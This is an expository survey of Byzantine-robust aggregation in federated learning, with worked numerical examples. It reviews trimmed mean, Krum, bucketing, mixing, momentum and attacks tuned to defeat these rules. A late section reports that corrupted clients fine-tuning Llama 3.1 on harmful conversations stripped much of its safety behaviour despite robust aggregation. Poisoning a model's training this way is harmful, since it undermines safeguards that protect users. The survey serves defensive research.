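Suppose ten clients are all honest. For some parameter, eight send 0 and two with different data send −1, so the honest mean is −0.2. With b = 2, the trimmed mean drops both −1s and two of the 0s and returns 0. Multi-Krum with k = 8 keeps the eight 0s and also returns 0, as does the median. Each rule therefore has a squared error of 0.04. The variance of the updates is 0.16, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.25, which equals the lower bound b/(n − b) for f = 0.

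The floor applies to every rule that uses only the updates, so no such rule can do better here and still withstand two corrupted clients. Any such rule that withstands b corrupted clients must ignore a group of up to b clients whenever all the others agree, even if every client is honest.

A group of more than b clients influences the result, but by less than its share of the clients. The table shows how the result changes as more of the ten clients send −1.

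| Clients sending −1 | Honest mean | Trimmed mean, b = 2 | Multi-Krum, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.17 | −0.125 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

In a real model, different clients are unusual for different parameters, so a client that looks ordinary overall can still send outlying values for some of them. Suppose a digit classifier has one weight from each pixel to each class, and ten clients each hold images of a different digit. One pixel is lit only in images of a 7. At the start, the model gives every digit a probability of 10%. With a step size of 1, the client with the 7s sends +0.9 for the weight from this pixel to the class "7", and the other nine send 0 because the pixel is dark in all their images. The plain mean would raise the weight by 0.09, but trimming with b = 1 deletes the 0.9, so the weight stays at zero in every round.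 The same happens with all other features that appear in only one client's data.

### An error that more rounds do not remove

In theorems, the heterogeneity G² bounds how much honest clients differ. At every setting of the parameters, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average gradient, averaged over the honest clients, must be at most G².

*Fixing by Mixing* gives a bound for clients that send one full gradient per round. If the combining rule has robustness coefficient κ, then after T rounds the server can pick out a model at which the squared length of the honest average gradient is at most

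4κG² + 4LΔ/T,

where L is the largest curvature of the loss and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. This gradient is zero at a minimum, so its length shows how far training is from finished. Longer training shrinks 4LΔ/T, but 4κG² stays however many rounds the server runs.

More data per client does not necessarily help either. When clients are i.i.d., more data brings their gradients closer to a common one, which lowers the error due to corruption. The gradients of non-i.i.d. clients instead approach different ones. For example, a client who photographs dogs still sends an update based on dog photos after taking a thousand more. Averaging each client's gradients over several rounds reduces noise but does not remove this difference.

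Chen and colleagues prove that the floor is unavoidable by turning the −1 and 0 split into a training problem. The model has one parameter w. For b honest clients the loss is cG(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. For all other clients, including the f corrupted ones, it is cGw², which is lowest at 0. The constant c makes the heterogeneity exactly G². Every client trains correctly. In each round n − b clients send the same update, so a rule that withstands b corrupted clients must return that update, and the model moves as if the other b clients did not exist. It ends at 0, unless the step size keeps it from converging at all. The squared length of the honest average gradient at 0 is

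bG²/(n − f − b).

With ten honest clients, b = 2 and cG = 1, the average loss is lowest at w = −0.2, where it is 0.16. The server ends at w = 0, where the average loss is 0.20 and its squared gradient is 0.16, a quarter of G² = 0.64. The result holds for any constant step size and any number of local steps per round. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound of 90κG² for clients that take many local steps, so the floor has the right order, although the factor of 90 leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

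### Differences that grow with the gradient

Assuming a finite G is strict, because the same G must hold at every setting of the parameters, however far from the solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), show that this assumption fails even when two clients fit a straight line through the origin, y = wx. The first client holds the point x = 1, y = 0 and the second holds x = 0, y = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the first client's gradient is w. The second client's gradient is always 0, because its prediction is 0 whatever w is. The variance of the two gradients is w²/4, which grows without limit as w moves away from 0, so no finite G is large enough and the bound 4κG² does not apply.

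They replace the assumption with one that allows the differences to grow as the model moves away from the optimum:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖honest average gradient‖².

In the two-client example, the average gradient is w/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough. Setting B = 0 recovers the old assumption.

The new assumption covers more problems, but it also lowers the share of corruption that any algorithm can survive. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error unless

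f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is 1/2 for B² = 0, 1/3 for B² = 1, 1/4 for B² = 2 and 1/12 for B² = 10.

A simplified version of their proof shows why a corrupted minority can be enough. Of ten clients, three are honest and have a loss that is lowest at w = 0. Four more are honest but have a flat loss, so their gradient is always zero. The three corrupted clients train on the same loss as the first three, shifted so that it is lowest at w = 1,000. The server cannot determine which of the two groups of three is corrupted. The correct answer is 0 in one case and 1,000 in the other, so any answer the server gives is at least 500 off in one of them. The attackers could have chosen any number in place of 1,000, so this error has no upper limit. With b = 3, the trimmed mean deletes all six non-zero values wherever w lies between 0 and 1,000, so the model never leaves its starting point. Only 30%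 of the clients are corrupted, but they are as numerous as the honest clients whose data affect this parameter. The honest gradients here satisfy the assumption with G = 0 and B² = 4/3, for which 1/(2 + B²) is exactly 0.3.

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L_max is ten times μ, B² is 19, and the theoretical guarantee holds only when fewer than 4.8% of clients are corrupted. The smallest B that fits a particular problem may be much lower.

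Below the limit, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LΔ/((1 − κB²)T),

as long as κB² is below 1. Uneven data therefore raise the floor and also slow the training. With 20 clients, f = 4 and κ = 1/3, the floor is G²/3 for B = 0 and G² for B² = 2, and the second setting also needs three times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues saw such a slowdown in their experiments but leave open whether every rule suffers from it.

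They knew of no rule with a κ as low as f/(n − 2f), and concluded that existing rules reach the best possible order of error but break down too early. The trimmed mean closes this gap because its exact coefficient is f/(n − 2f) when b = f. Substituting this into κB² < 1 gives f/n < 1/(2 + B²). For B = 0 the floor becomes fG²/(n − 2f), which matches Chen and colleagues' lower bound for b = f. When clients send one full gradient per round, no rule that uses only the updates has a better worst case than the trimmed mean.

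An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that the lower limit matters in practice. Ten honest clients each held a single digit and trained a linear classifier, while one to nine corrupted clients sent reversed gradients. Allouah and colleagues tried the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and the geometric median, each after a step described below that mixes neighbouring updates. All four failed once the corrupted share passed a quarter, at four corrupted clients out of 14. That fits a B² of about 2. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the experiment tested only four rules against one attack, and another rule might succeed.

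### Averaging random groups first

Two repairs make the updates more alike before the robust rule sees them. In 2022, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proposed bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the n updates and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages each group.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages.

In the earlier example where Krum and the median return 0, four honest clients send 1, while the other four honest clients and both corrupted clients send 0. The honest mean is 0.5. With s = 2, the ten clients form five pairs, and a pair with one 0 and one 1 averages 0.5. The median of the five averages is 0.5 in 95% of the 945 possible pairings and 0 in the rest.

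Grouping helps because averaging s honest updates divides their variance by about s, while each corrupted client spoils at most one group. With 100 clients, f = 2 and s = 5, the server applies Krum to 20 averages, of which at most two are corrupted. The published bound on Krum's squared error falls from about 6 times the variance V of the honest updates to roughly 1.3 times V. If the operator makes s proportional to n/f, the error has the same order as the floor, f/n. But *Fixing by Mixing* points out that this error is an average over the random groupings. A single unlucky grouping can give a much larger error.

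Bucketing also reduces the number of corrupted clients that a rule can withstand. With three corrupted clients out of ten, the median is safe without bucketing. If the clients are first averaged in random pairs, the three corrupted clients land in different pairs in two thirds of draws, and then three of the five averages are corrupted. Wang and colleagues note that buckets of two (s = 2) lower the share of corrupted clients that a rule can withstand from one half to one quarter in the worst case.

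In 2026, they trained an image classifier on MNIST digits with 20 clients. To make the data uneven, they distributed half of the examples at random and the other half in order of their labels. The corrupted clients sent the mean of the honest clients' updates, reversed and enlarged. Rules that withstood at least six corrupted clients without bucketing failed with bucketing when there were more than four.

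### Averaging nearest neighbours first

*Fixing by Mixing* proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in 2023 to get the same benefit without random draws:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − b updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the mean of those n − b.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n new updates.

In the example with four honest 1s and six 0s, b is 2, so each update is replaced by the mean of its eight nearest updates, including itself. For a client that sent 0, these are the six 0s and two of the 1s, and their mean is 0.25. For a client that sent 1, they are the four 1s and four of the 0s, and their mean is 0.5. Krum then returns 0.25 instead of 0, which halves its error and reduces the ratio of its squared error to the variance from 1 to 0.25.

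When b = f, mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). Chen and colleagues extended this bound to b > f, where it becomes 12b(κ + 1)/(n − f). The table applies the bound for b = f to Krum with 100 clients and compares the result with the exact coefficient of the trimmed mean.

| Corrupted clients | Krum, upper bound | Krum after mixing, upper bound | Trimmed mean, exact |
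|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 0.13 |

Mixing improves the guarantee tenfold when one client is corrupted, but not at all when ten are. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula gives a gain only when the corrupted fraction f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one ninth for any κ. This limit applies to the proof and not to mixing itself, which improved Krum in the example above with a fifth of the clients corrupted.

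Mixing cannot lower the trimmed mean's worst-case coefficient, which is already at its lower bound, but it can still help on ordinary updates. In an earlier example, four pairs of honest clients each changed a different one of four parameters, two corrupted clients sent only zeros, and the trimmed mean was zero for every parameter. With mixing, each honest client's new update also contains the changes of most other pairs. If each pair's new updates omit a different one of the other pairs' changes, the trimmed mean is at least 0.17 for every parameter, compared with an honest mean of 0.25. Mixing does not help the two clients who send −1 while eight send 0. Their new values are −0.25, the other eight stay at 0, and trimming with b = 2 removes both −0.25s.

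In tests by Wang and colleagues, mixing let most rules tolerate more corrupted clients. With half of the data sorted by label, these rules lost accuracy when more than six of the 20 clients were corrupted, but with mixing they stayed accurate even with nine. Mixing helped less as the data became less even. With six corrupted clients, it helped the trimmed mean and the median when up to 60% of the data were sorted, but both failed even with mixing when more than 80% were sorted. Honest updates are then so far apart that an honest client's n − b nearest neighbours often include corrupted ones, and mixing spreads the corruption.

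### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The rule of Wang and colleagues ignores every update farther than a set radius from the current estimate, and it works without mixing. The table shows its accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, with six of 20 clients corrupted and the same enlarged reversed attack. None of the rules in the table uses mixing or bucketing.

| Rule | 50% of data sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
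|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 75.4 | 75.0 | 15.5 |
| Median | 86.8 | 52.8 | 9.2 |
| Krum | 93.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 |
| Radius rule | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 |

The radius rule can easily exclude the corrupted updates in this attack because each is the honest mean multiplied by −7, which lies far from every honest update. The rule's guarantee is also weaker than its results. For 20 clients and f = 6, its published κ is at most 14.4, compared with exactly 0.75 for the trimmed mean. Starting from 0, with an assumed corrupted share of 20%, the radius is 0.89, so the server also ignores both −1s from the minority of two.

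*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that can remain even if a server removes exactly the corrupted clients. The labels among the remaining clients may be out of balance, and equal weights do not correct this. The server therefore learns the clients' weights along with the model. It looks for the parameters and weights that together minimize the weighted loss, with no weight above a cap and at most s clients given a weight above zero. Setting s = n − b and the cap to 1/(n − b) gives ordinary selection, while a higher cap allows unequal weights. Each round needs two exchanges because the server sends out a trial model and the clients report their losses and gradients on it before the server adjusts the weights.

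Parsa and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 200 clients, very uneven data and 40% of the clients sending reversed gradients. It beat the rules they compared it with, and they report similar results for five attacks on two datasets. However, a server that minimises the weighted loss tends to favour clients whose losses are easy to lower. In the ten-client example, it reaches a loss of zero by giving the two minority clients no weight and setting w to 0. Learning the weights can rebalance labels among the remaining clients, but the objective does not stop the server from dropping an honest minority.

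### The case for the plain mean

Peng and colleagues prove that the plain mean can beat robust rules when corrupted clients change only labels. Their proof uses the fact that, if f of n clients are corrupted, the plain mean of all updates equals the honest mean plus f/n times the difference between the corrupted clients' average and the honest mean. If A is the largest distance from a poisoned gradient to the honest average, the error is therefore at most (f/n)A. A is bounded for poisoned labels but not for crafted updates. The trimmed mean can have an error even when the corrupted update is harmless, because it also deletes honest values.

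Let ξ be the largest distance from any honest client's gradient to the honest average, and ρ the largest ratio of a rule's error to ξ. In the first version of their proof, Peng and colleagues show that the squared gradient after many rounds is at most 10(f/n)²A² for the plain mean and at most 10ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. When at most a third of the clients are corrupted, no robust rule can have a ρ below f/(n − 2f). With ten clients, one of them corrupted, f/n is 0.1 and the lowest possible ρ is 0.125, so the plain mean has a smaller bound than any robust rule whenever A is less than 1.25ξ.

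That condition fails for i.i.d. clients, whose ξ is small, but becomes plausible when the clients' data are very uneven. For the softmax classifier, Peng and colleagues prove that A and ξ have the same order of magnitude if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. In their experiments with one class per client, A and ξ were also close for neural networks. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats all clients alike can have an error of lower order than (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ², so the plain mean achieves the best possible order of error when A is at most about ξ.

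The experiment used MNIST, a small neural network and ten clients, one of which flipped some or all of its labels. The trimmed mean used b = 1. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the current average, and LFighter groups the gradients into clusters and discards those that look poisoned. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| a | Labels flipped | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
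|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 94.4 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| 1 | all | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

The plain mean was more accurate than the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations of a and flipping rate that Peng and colleagues tried. At a = 0.01, with no labels flipped, deleting one value from each end lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. Because no client was corrupted in that test, it is the clearest measurement of what trimming does to honest clients with unusual data.

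The plain mean beat every other rule only when the data were extremely uneven or the client flipped only part of its labels. At a = 0.1 with all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter were about 11 points better, and LFighter was also 11 points better at a = 0.03. With i.i.d. data and a linear classifier, the plain mean was clearly the worst. When two or three of the ten clients had flipped labels, it still generally did best with one class per client, although every rule lost accuracy.

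Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean when the clients' data are uneven enough or when poisoned labels disturb the gradients no more than honest differences do. A group of hospitals with different patients and occasional coding errors may fit this description, but an open network does not. Even among hospitals, one faulty machine that sends 10²⁰ for a parameter would ruin a model trained with the plain mean. Limiting the length of each update would bound the damage and keep unusual clients' updates in the average as long as they stayed within the limit.

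### What exclusion costs the excluded

The average loss doesn't show which clients do worse under a robust rule. In the ten-client example, where two clients have loss (w + 1)² and eight have loss w², the plain mean leads to w = −0.2 and a robust rule with b = 2 leads to w = 0.

| Model | Loss of each minority client | Loss of each majority client | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
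| w = 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

The average loss rises by 0.04, but each minority client's loss rises by 0.36, while the majority is slightly better off. The minority clients would get the same model if they didn't take part. If the eight are city hospitals and the two are rural clinics with different patients, the clinics supply computing time but receive a model fitted to the city hospitals. An operator who checks only the average accuracy may not notice. Raising b for extra safety increases the number of honest clients the server can ignore in this way.

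Exclusion also reinforces itself, because as the model comes to fit the majority, the majority's updates shrink towards zero and the minority's do not. At w = 0, the eight clients send 0 and the other two still send −1, so a server that drops the longest updates would drop those two as well.

Validation data can break this pattern, but only if they contain examples like the minority's in roughly the right proportion. The amount of local training also matters. Suppose the server's validation loss is exactly the average loss of all ten clients. If every client trains to completion on its own data, a minority client at w = 0 sends −1. Applied alone, this update raises the validation loss from 0.2 to 0.8, so Zeno ranks it last. FedGreed's poor results on very uneven data may have a similar cause. If the clients take short steps instead, a minority client sends −0.1, which lowers the loss from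 0.2 to 0.17. Zeno then ranks the two minority updates first, and with b = 2 the model settles close to −0.17, near the best value of −0.2.

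## Corrupted updates that look ordinary

A corrupted client can keep its influence by sending updates that resemble everyone else's, even if honest clients with unusual data lose theirs. Trimming limits how far such a corrupted client can move each parameter, but no rule that uses only the updates can eliminate its influence.

### Two corrupted values of 1.2

Suppose the two corrupted clients in the ten-client example send 1.2 instead of 100. The honest values still run from 0.8 to 1.2 and average 1.0.

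| Rule | Both send 100 | Both send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.8 | 1.04 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Multi-Krum, k = 8 | 1.0 | 1.09 |

The trimmed mean is 1.05 in both cases because it deletes 0.8, one 0.9 and the two largest values. The 1.2s shift it as far as the 100s did, which was already the maximum possible shift.

Multi-Krum does worse than before. Three clients now send 1.2, and each has a sum of squared distances of only 0.10, compared with 0.11 for each 0.9 and 0.28 for the 0.8. The server keeps all three 1.2s, drops the 0.8 and one 0.9, and returns 8.7/8 = 1.0875. The error is 0.0875, of which 0.05 comes from the two corrupted values and 0.0375 from dropping the two low honest ones. The error bound in *FedLNS* also separates these effects, with one term for the weight of the corrupted updates that the server keeps and another for how poorly the remaining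 honest clients represent all the honest ones.

The plain mean is closer to 1.0 than either robust rule here. Validation data help only a little. If the validation loss is lowest at 1.0, the updates at 0.8 and 1.2 tie for the lowest score, so Zeno with b = 2 drops two of those four updates and returns a value between 1.0 and 1.05.

### When a small shift matters

None of these errors would do much harm in one round, because the step is at most 9% too long and has the right sign. But the same shift can reverse a shorter step. If we subtract 1.04 from all ten values, the honest mean becomes −0.04 and the spread is unchanged. The trimmed mean is then 0.01 and Multi-Krum returns 0.05, so both rules move the model up although the honest mean would move it down. This is most likely late in training, when the average gradient is small.

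With small steps, the honest clients' average loss falls as long as the combined update points less than 90 degrees away from the honest average. An error shorter than the honest average cannot turn the update that far. The squared error is at most κV, so the angle is guaranteed to stay below 90 degrees if κV is smaller than the squared length of the honest average. For the trimmed mean with ten clients and b = f = 2, κ is 1/3, so the guarantee requires V to be less than three times that squared length. In the shifted example, V is 9.4 times the squared length, so the guarantee does not apply. *Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025) describes a similar earlier result in which corrupted clients turn the output of the median, the trimmed mean or Krum against the honest average once the honest variance is large enough.

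Small shifts also add up across parameters. The shift of 0.05 in the example is about 0.4 standard deviations of the honest values. If corrupted clients cause such a shift in each of a million parameters, the error vector has a length of about 400 standard deviations. It could reverse the update unless the honest average is longer than that. Even an error at right angles to the honest average can raise the loss, because the loss curves upward and a long step sideways can increase it.

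Over many rounds, a constant push adds up much faster than random noise. In the earlier calculation, the push reached 40σ after 100 rounds and the noise 2.5σ. The curvature of the loss eventually stops the drift, so the same small push does the most damage in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the loss for one parameter is cw²/2, the honest gradient is cw. If the combined gradient is always 0.05 too high, the model stops drifting where cw = −0.05. With c = 1, this is at w = −0.05 and the extra loss is 0.00125. With c = 0.01, the model drifts to w = −5 and the extra loss is 0.125.

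More rounds do not remove this error if the server treats each round separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any rule that ignores past rounds can leave a non-zero error forever, even on a strongly convex problem.

### Averaging each client's gradients over time

An example with 100 clients and b = 20 shows how information from past rounds can help. In one case, all the clients are honest, and each sends 1 in a random tenth of the rounds and 0 otherwise, so the correct value is 0.1. In the other case, the 80 honest clients always send 0, so the correct value is 0, but about ten of the 20 corrupted clients send 1 in each round. The server receives about ten 1s and ninety 0s in both cases, so a rule that uses only the current round is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

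Averaging each client's updates over many rounds distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, every client's average is about 0.1. In the second, the honest clients average 0 and the corrupted ones about 0.5. The trimmed mean of these averages is about 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is correct both times.

Clients can keep such an average themselves with momentum, a running average that gives recent gradients more weight:

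new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × new gradient,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Each client sends this average instead of its latest gradient. If the differences between honest clients are fresh noise in every round, momentum divides their standard deviation by √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), which is 4.4 for γ = 0.9 and 14 for γ = 0.99. The range in which a corrupted value can hide shrinks by about the same factor. In the ten-client example, the remaining error of 0.05 would fall to about 0.004. The averaging has to happen before the server trims, because averaging the trimmed results would leave a constant shift unchanged.

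However, the average contains old gradients, which the clients computed for models that have since changed. With γ = 0.99, the gradients are 99 rounds old on average. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* balances the two effects by using a larger γ, and so longer averaging, with smaller steps. For i.i.d. clients that send one gradient per round, the paper proves that the squared gradient then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. This holds for the trimmed mean, the median and a variant of Krum, for any f below n/2.

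Its experiments used 15 clients on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with five corrupted clients and four attacks. With momentum (γ = 0.99), the rules covered by the theorem reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced their accuracy. However, a rule that drops the longest updates did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

Momentum removes only differences that change from round to round, so it helps much less when clients hold different data. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them corrupted. Momentum and several local steps per round each made the robust rules more resistant on i.i.d. data, but neither did so consistently on non-i.i.d. data. Momentum also requires clients to take part often. A phone that joins one round in a thousand can only average its new gradient with one from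 a long outdated model.

### Crude noise and tuned attacks

Many tests of robust rules have corrupted clients send large random numbers. We learn little about the trimmed mean from these tests, because it is already proven that no surviving value lies outside the honest range. If the rule fails, b is probably too small or the code is wrong. If it passes, we still don't know what corrupted clients can do with values inside that range.

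Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, tested both kinds of attack with 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted, and b = f. In the MNIST tests, half the images of each digit went to one group of clients and the rest to the other groups. The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model misclassified. One tuned attack is designed to defeat trimming, and another keeps corrupted updates about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another.

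| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Tuned against trimming | Tuned to stay close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain mean | 5 | 90 | 7 | 32 | 90 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 | 19 |
| MNIST | Median | 5 | 16 | 9 | 23 | 19 |
| MNIST | Krum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain mean | 22 | 72 | 30 | 83 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 25 | 26 | 32 | 79 | 25 |
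| CIFAR-10 | Median | 25 | 25 | 30 | 84 | 27 |

Noise raised the trimmed mean's error by at most one percentage point, so a test with noise alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust. But the attack tuned against trimming raised its error from 6% to 27% on MNIST and from 25% to 79% on CIFAR-10. Under this attack, the trimmed mean was hardly better than the plain mean.

Krum appears to withstand all the attacks in the table, but an attack tuned against it raised its error on MNIST to 90%. The same attack raised the trimmed mean's error only to 8%. Tests of a rule therefore have to include attacks tuned against it, and even those show only the least damage that attackers can do. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested SLVR, where the rules they compared differed only once the attackers adapted.

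*Blades* (2022), a benchmark of six rules against six attacks on three datasets, similarly concluded that earlier studies may have overrated the rules because their tests were too narrow. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, adjusted two well-known attacks from the i.i.d. literature to the larger spread of non-i.i.d. updates. The adjusted attacks were much more effective, and often did more damage than attacks designed to exploit that spread. The paper warns that weak tests can create a "false sense of security".

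Shestakov and colleagues tested a rule that relies on trusted data and found that uneven data lowered accuracy more than twice as much under attack. Without an attack, going from i.i.d. data to a = 0.2 lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 84.2%. When 70% of the clients sent updates designed to turn the average in the wrong direction, the same change lowered it from 82.7% to 66.9%. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests vary the number of corrupted clients, how often they take part and how uneven the data are, and that they report differences between clients as well as average accuracy.

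### Adding copies of a typical update

Fang and colleagues argue that the older rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. Their method, FoundationFL, adds copies of one client's update before trimming:

1. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. This gives two extreme vectors.
2. It measures the distance from each update to the nearer of these two vectors.
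3. It picks the update for which this distance is greatest and adds n/2 copies of it.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to all the updates, including the copies.

In the ten-client example with two corrupted values of 1.2, the extremes are 0.8 and 1.2, so the server picks 1.0 and adds five copies of it. The trimmed mean of the 15 values with b = 2 is 1.03, which is better than the 1.05 from plain trimming. If the corrupted clients send 100 instead, the extremes are 0.8 and 100, so the server picks 1.2 and the result is 1.12, which is worse than plain trimming.

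On MNIST, the trimmed mean with copies had an error of 5% under every attack in the table above. On CIFAR-10, its error was at most 25%, compared with 79% without copies. When each MNIST client held only four digits, the attack tuned against trimming led to an error of 9% with copies and 42% without. The error stayed at or below 12% when 45% of the clients were corrupted, but reached 64% under one attack when half were corrupted.

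The guarantee is much weaker than these results. The convergence proof assumes that the server generates the added updates from clean data of its own, but the algorithm copies a client's update, which may be corrupted. With 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted, a bad choice would add 50 more corrupted updates to the average, far more than b = 20 allows for. When Fang and colleagues used the chosen update alone, the error reached 91% under two of the attacks, which suggests that the server did choose corrupted updates.

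They assume that attackers know the rule and see every client's update but cannot see the copies. The server chooses which update to copy by a fixed calculation on the updates, so such attackers could work out its choice. They do not describe any of the 12 attacks they tested as exploiting this. They also attribute the method's success partly to the lower variance of the updates, but variance falls automatically when a third of the updates are identical. The results justify testing the method further, but they do not show that older rules suffice.

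### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models used bad data instead of crafted updates. In *FedLNS*, 200 clients trained small models from scratch, and the server drew 20 clients per round for 200 rounds. Corrupted clients kept their text but trained the model to predict random word pieces instead of the correct ones. The table gives the perplexity of a GPT-style model on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

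| Rule | No corrupted clients, i.i.d. | 40% corrupted, i.i.d. | Increase, i.i.d. | Increase, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1,243 | 1,591 | 28% | 32% |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 | 36% | 48% |
| Median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 18% | 35% |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 | 17% | 29% |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 | 3% | 5% |

The trimmed mean did worse than the plain mean, which has no protection. With b = 8, it averaged only four of the 20 values for each parameter. The sample also contained more than eight corrupted clients in 40% of the rounds, and at least ten in 23%, so the guarantee often did not apply. Multi-Krum used the same samples but averaged 12 updates. The three methods ranked in the same order for a BERT-style model, which learns to fill in hidden words. With 40% of clients corrupted, its perplexity rose by about 60% with the trimmed mean, 20% with the plain mean and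 10% with Multi-Krum.

FedLNS uses only the parameters that rescale signals inside the network. The server stores each client's latest changes to these parameters, compares the current clients with the median of that record, and drops a group of clients if it clearly stands apart. The evaluation excludes attackers who imitate honest changes, so it does not show how well the method works against corrupted updates that look ordinary. The GPT-style model was also very weak, with a perplexity above 1,200 even without corrupted clients, whereas well-trained language models score below 100 on such text.

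Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested a more capable model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Clients fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Honest clients trained on ordinary conversations and corrupted ones on harmful conversations. The table gives safety scores with 30% of the clients corrupted. The score measures how often the model avoids forbidden content when given harmful requests.

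| Honest clients' data | No corrupted clients | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 90.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 60.2 |
| WildChat | 84.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 46.0 |

Neither rule offered much protection, and on the second dataset both did worse than the plain mean. An operator who measured only quality would have missed the damage, because on the first dataset the model's score for helpful answers rose from 2.72 to 3.18 under the plain mean. Tao and colleagues restored most of the safety with a classifier that detects malicious updates, but the classifier needs labelled examples of such updates before training starts.

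### Arbitrary updates and bad data

Arbitrary updates can do at least as much harm as bad data, because a corrupted client can always send the update it would have computed from bad data. In earlier theory, both led to about the same training error, but in experiments crafted updates often reduced accuracy on new examples more than bad data did.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, explain the gap through stability, which measures how much the final model's loss on any example can change if one training example of one honest client changes. A stable method performs about as well on new examples as on its training data. They studied the rule that averages the n − f updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. For convex losses, corruption adds a term of f/(n − f) to the instability when clients can only supply bad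 data, and this bound is tight up to a constant. For arbitrary updates the bound has the term 2√(f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) instead. With 15 clients, these terms are as follows:

| Corrupted clients | Bad data | Arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 14.97 |

The figures for arbitrary updates are upper limits, so the table alone does not prove that the gap is real. Boudou and colleagues therefore built a small learning problem with 15 clients and ran a crafted attack against it. The attack caused clearly more instability than the best possible attack with bad data, and the instability grew with the number of corrupted clients. This is because bad data are fixed before training and can act only through the gradients of the loss, whereas a client that sends arbitrary updates can react in each round and amplify small differences.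 For non-convex losses, their upper limits for the two cases suggest a gap but do not prove one.

In the image tests, flipped labels also did less damage than the attack tuned against trimming. They left the trimmed mean's error at 6% on MNIST and raised it to 32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27% and 79% under the tuned attack. But harmful conversations were enough to remove most of the language model's safety training.

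Boudou and colleagues suggest that clients could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they computed their updates correctly from data they had committed to, without revealing the data. An attacker who could otherwise send any update could then only supply bad data. The proofs would not have helped in the tests of Tao and colleagues, where the corrupted clients trained as instructed.
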